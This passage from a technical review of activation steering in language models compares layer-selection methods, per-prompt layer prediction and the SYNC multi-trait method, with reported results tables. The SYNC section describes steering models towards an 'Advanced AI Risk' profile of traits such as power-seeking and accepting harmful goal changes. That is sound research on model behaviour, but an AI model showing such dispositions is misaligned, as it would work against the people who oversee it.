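The closest evidence on the second problem comes from steering one behaviour at several layers. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered five Llama and Qwen models towards one persona trait at a time, at two or three layers. In one version, they chose all the layers using scores from the unsteered model. In the other, they added one vector, recomputed the vectors and layer scores from the steered activations, and then chose the next layer. With their main scoring method, recomputing gave a worse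 result in 8 of 10 comparisons, though never by more than 2.4 percentage points. Scores from the unsteered model therefore seem to remain usable after the first vector is added, at least when the vectors push towards the same behaviour.

Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, also found that single-layer tests predict well which combinations will work. For each question, they took the three layers with the largest individual effects and compared them with the best of all 4,960 possible sets of three. The shortcut was statistically indistinguishable from the full search in 15 of 24 configurations, and on average it was never more than about 2.6 points behind. They think this works because vectors for the same behaviour at neighbouring layers point in similar directions, so one layer can nearly substitute for another.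 Vectors for different behaviours often point in different directions, so the shortcut may be less reliable for them.

### Why a layer that reads a behaviour well may steer it badly

The most direct way to choose a layer is a steering sweep, which means adding the vector at each candidate layer and scoring the model's answers. Kang and colleagues did this for language, conciseness and refusal suppression. Another method needs less compute. The researcher checks how well each layer's activations separate examples that show the behaviour from examples that don't, using activations already recorded to make the vector.

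Choosing layers by separation alone can give poor results. When Nguyen and colleagues chose all the layers from the unsteered model, choosing by separation did worse than choosing at random in 10 of 15 comparisons, and worse than no steering in five. Some of the gaps are tiny, but on the smallest of the three Qwen models, steering at three layers chosen by separation lowered the average probability of the intended answer from 64% to 56%.

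Adding a second measurement to separation helped. LayerNavigator, an earlier method, combines separation with how consistently the individual examples point along the steering vector, and it beat random choice in 13 of 15 comparisons. TopoSteer instead measures how widely the differences between paired examples spread out. Its main version won seven comparisons against LayerNavigator and lost seven, while a variant that ignores the lengths of the differences won ten and lost four.

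A classifier can separate examples at a layer using information that later layers ignore. Suppose a behaviour depends on coordinate $x$ of the residual stream but not on coordinate $y$. At one layer, examples with and without the behaviour differ by (1, 5) on average, and $y$ varies little within each group. A classifier can separate the groups almost perfectly by reading $y$, but adding a steering vector of length 1 along this difference moves $x$ by only 0.20. At another layer, the groups overlap more but differ by (3, 1) on average, so a steering vector of length 1 along that difference moves $x$ by 0.95.

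Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that a trained classifier was over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, yet steering at early layers had no effect. Billa better predicted where steering would work by applying the model's final output step to each layer's activations and counting how often the correct next token ranked first. Steering at the layer with the highest count had at least 99.7% of the best layer's effect for four of five types of question, but almost none for geography.

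These questions had single-token answers, such as the country whose capital is Paris, and the highest counts came in the last few layers. Steering for behaviours such as sycophancy usually works best near the middle of a model, so using the same score to choose layers for those vectors might place them too deep.

Steering at a very late layer may also leave the model too few layers to act on the vector. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotions in three models that take text, audio and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a classifier read the emotion best at the last layer, 27, but steering worked best at layer 20. In the other two models, the best layers for reading and steering were 10 and 9 layers apart. In one of these, the best reading layer came before the best steering layer, so a lack of remaining layers can't explain every mismatch.

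Wang and colleagues report that steering towards joy was about 26 times as effective in the middle-to-late zone as at the best reading layer, but this compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Layer 18 alone was about seven times as effective as layer 27, raising the measured probability of joy by 0.15 instead of 0.02, though the confidence intervals overlap. Reading accuracy correlated with steering effect across layers, at 0.36 to 0.55, so it was of some use for choosing where to steer.

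The evidence from three other papers is mixed. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at a layer chosen by classifier accuracy disappeared after a few layers, whereas steering a range of layers changed the output. In a medical case in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a classifier was 81.5% accurate, but steering didn't correct the model's answers. By contrast, *Selective Steering* (2026) reports that choosing layers by separation was essential, because steering at early or random layers had little effect. Its criterion is stricter, requiring the two groups to have opposite signs along the steering direction, and its method preserves the length of the activations.

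Separation is therefore a reasonable way to narrow down the candidates, but a steering sweep should make the final choice.

### The best layer varies between prompts

Even a full sweep usually picks the layer that works best on average, which may be a poor choice for a particular prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) measured this in *Where to Steer* on 13 sets of two-option questions with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The best layer for an individual question was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer on Llama and 6.5 on Qwen. Using each question's best layer would raise steerability by an average of 55% on Llama and 86% on Qwen.

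Finding that layer requires knowing which answer shows the behaviour, so it isn't possible in ordinary use. Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict it:

1. Steer each training question at every layer and record the layer with the highest steerability.
2. Convert the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using a separate embedding model.
3. Train the network to predict the recorded layer from those numbers.
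4. For a new question, steer at the predicted layer.

They tested this with ordinary mean-difference vectors and with Learn to Steer, which computes a new vector for each prompt. They also tried steering at the two or three layers the network ranked highest. The table gives the average steerability.

| Vectors and model | Best fixed layer | Predicted layer | Top two layers | Top three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
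| Mean difference, Llama | 1.26 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.61 |
| Mean difference, Qwen | 1.49 | 1.68 | 2.09 | 2.06 |
| Learn to Steer, Llama | 2.10 | 2.36 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| Learn to Steer, Qwen | 1.89 | 2.07 | 1.15 | 1.03 |

Predicting a single layer raised steerability by 10% to 19%. For the mean-difference vectors, the increase was roughly a third of the possible gain on Llama and a seventh on Qwen. A question's second- or third-best layer also beat the fixed layer on average, so the network didn't have to find the exact best one.

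Steering at a second layer improved results with mean-difference vectors but roughly halved steerability with Learn to Steer vectors. The improvement may come partly from greater total strength, since the second layer adds more steering. On written answers about truthfulness and safety, steering at two or three layers generally did better than steering at one with both kinds of vector.

Nelwan and Wicaksono found more direct signs that the number of layers affects steering strength. When they searched for the best three layers for each question, a third of the choices on Llama 3 8B and 61% on Aya Expanse 8B included one of the first three layers, where the vector did almost nothing. Because the search had to pick three layers, including an ineffective one was a way to steer less. For the trait most prone to damaged text, severe cases rose from 30 with three layers to 261 with four and 624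 with five.

All of this work steers one behaviour at a time, and Gadgil and colleagues say they don't assume that their results carry over to steering several at once. If the results do carry over, any fixed assignment of behaviours to layers will be wrong for many prompts. For example, two behaviours might need the same layer on one prompt and different layers on another.

### How SYNC assigns layers

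SYNC, proposed by Wicaksana and colleagues, can change which layers it steers at every token. They motivate this with an unsteered Llama 3.1, in which the layers most aligned with power-seeking differed from those most aligned with accepting harmful goal changes, and both changed during the answer. SYNC needs no training beyond making the vectors, and it treats the prompt and the answer differently.

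While the model reads the prompt, SYNC adds the mean of all the trait vectors at every layer. At prompt position $j$ of $M$, counting from 0, it multiplies the mean by the coefficient and by

$$r_j = \left(\frac{M-j}{M}\right)^{\rho}$$

Every position gets the full strength when $\rho = 0$, while $\rho = 1$ makes the strength fall steadily, so the last token in a 100-token prompt gets 1% of the full strength. The researchers tried 0, 0.25 and 1 and kept the value that gave the best steerability for each combination of model, vectors and profile. For the four-trait "Advanced AI Risk" profile, they always chose 0.

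Once the model starts writing, SYNC stops adding the mean and gives each trait one layer at a time:

1. At every layer, measure the cosine similarity between the residual stream and each trait's vector.
2. Average each similarity over the last 32 tokens, which at first include prompt tokens, and subtract its running average since the start of the prompt. The result shows how far the similarity has risen above its usual level.
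3. Subtract the average rise of the other traits at the same layer. This difference is the trait's margin at that layer.
4. Take the pair of trait and layer with the largest margin, assign that layer to that trait, and continue down the list, skipping any trait or layer already assigned.
5. Add each trait's own vector at its assigned layer, with the full coefficient, and repeat for the next token.

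SYNC chooses each vector's layer at a token using measurements from the previous tokens, so adding a vector at that token can't affect the choice of its own layer there. It can affect later choices by changing the activations that SYNC measures next.

Here is an invented example with two traits and three layers.

| Layer | Rise for power-seeking | Rise for wealth-seeking | Margin for power-seeking | Margin for wealth-seeking |
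|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

The largest margin is 0.05, so power-seeking gets layer 10, and wealth-seeking then gets layer 20. Both traits rose most at layer 12, but SYNC steers neither there because it favours layers where one trait stands out from the others.

The margin that Wicaksana and colleagues call "sensitivity" measures how the activations line up with a vector, not how the answer responds to steering. Choosing a layer by this margin therefore has the same weakness as choosing one by reading accuracy. A rising similarity could even mean that the trait is already present and needs less steering. Stolfo and colleagues used a similar measurement in the opposite way, adding less of a vector when the activations already pointed along it.

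### Where SYNC's gains come from

SYNC had the highest steerability in 21 of 28 cases and beat both other methods significantly in 15. A lead counted as significant if it held in at least 95% of 1,000 random resamples of the prompts. SYNC lost on sycophancy with both models and both kinds of vector, and its other three losses were with supervised vectors on Llama. The next table shows steerability averaged over the four traits of the Advanced AI Risk profile.

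| Model and vectors | Merged vector at one layer | Fixed separate layers | SYNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unsupervised | 0.016 | 0.096 | 0.225 |
| Llama, supervised | 0.022 | 0.142 | 0.192 |
| Mistral, unsupervised | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.101 |
| Mistral, supervised | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.213 |

To find out which part of SYNC produced the gain, the researchers tested an intermediate version on this profile. It adds the mean vector throughout the prompt, as SYNC does, but keeps each trait at a fixed layer during the answer. This version achieved most of SYNC's gain over ordinary separate-layer injection, and its improvement was significant in three of the four combinations of model and vector type. Letting the layers change during the answer raised steerability further, but this increase was significant in only one combination.

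The fixed layers should have been easy to beat on Mistral, because three of the four were layers 0, 1 and 2. Changing layers during generation might show even less benefit over fixed layers chosen by a steering sweep.

The prompt phase may help mainly because it makes the steering stronger. With four traits, the mean contains a quarter of each vector, but SYNC adds it at all 32 layers. If these additions accumulated, each prompt token would receive eight times a trait's full vector, whereas separate-layer injection adds it once. The model also attends to the prompt at every later token, so steering the prompt can affect the whole answer.

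These results weaken the case for keeping vectors apart. Wicaksana and colleagues attribute the merged vector's poor results to destructive interference between traits that share one direction. But the most effective part of SYNC uses the same kind of mean. If the traits cancelled each other in that mean, adding it at every layer should mostly repeat the cancellation, unless the traits conflict only at certain depths. The merged vector was more likely too weak when added at one layer.

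Separate vectors may still contribute during the answer. The ablation can't show how much, because it has no version that steers only the prompt and none that switches to a merged vector after the prompt. If either matched the fixed-layer version, SYNC's results would give no reason to use separate layers.
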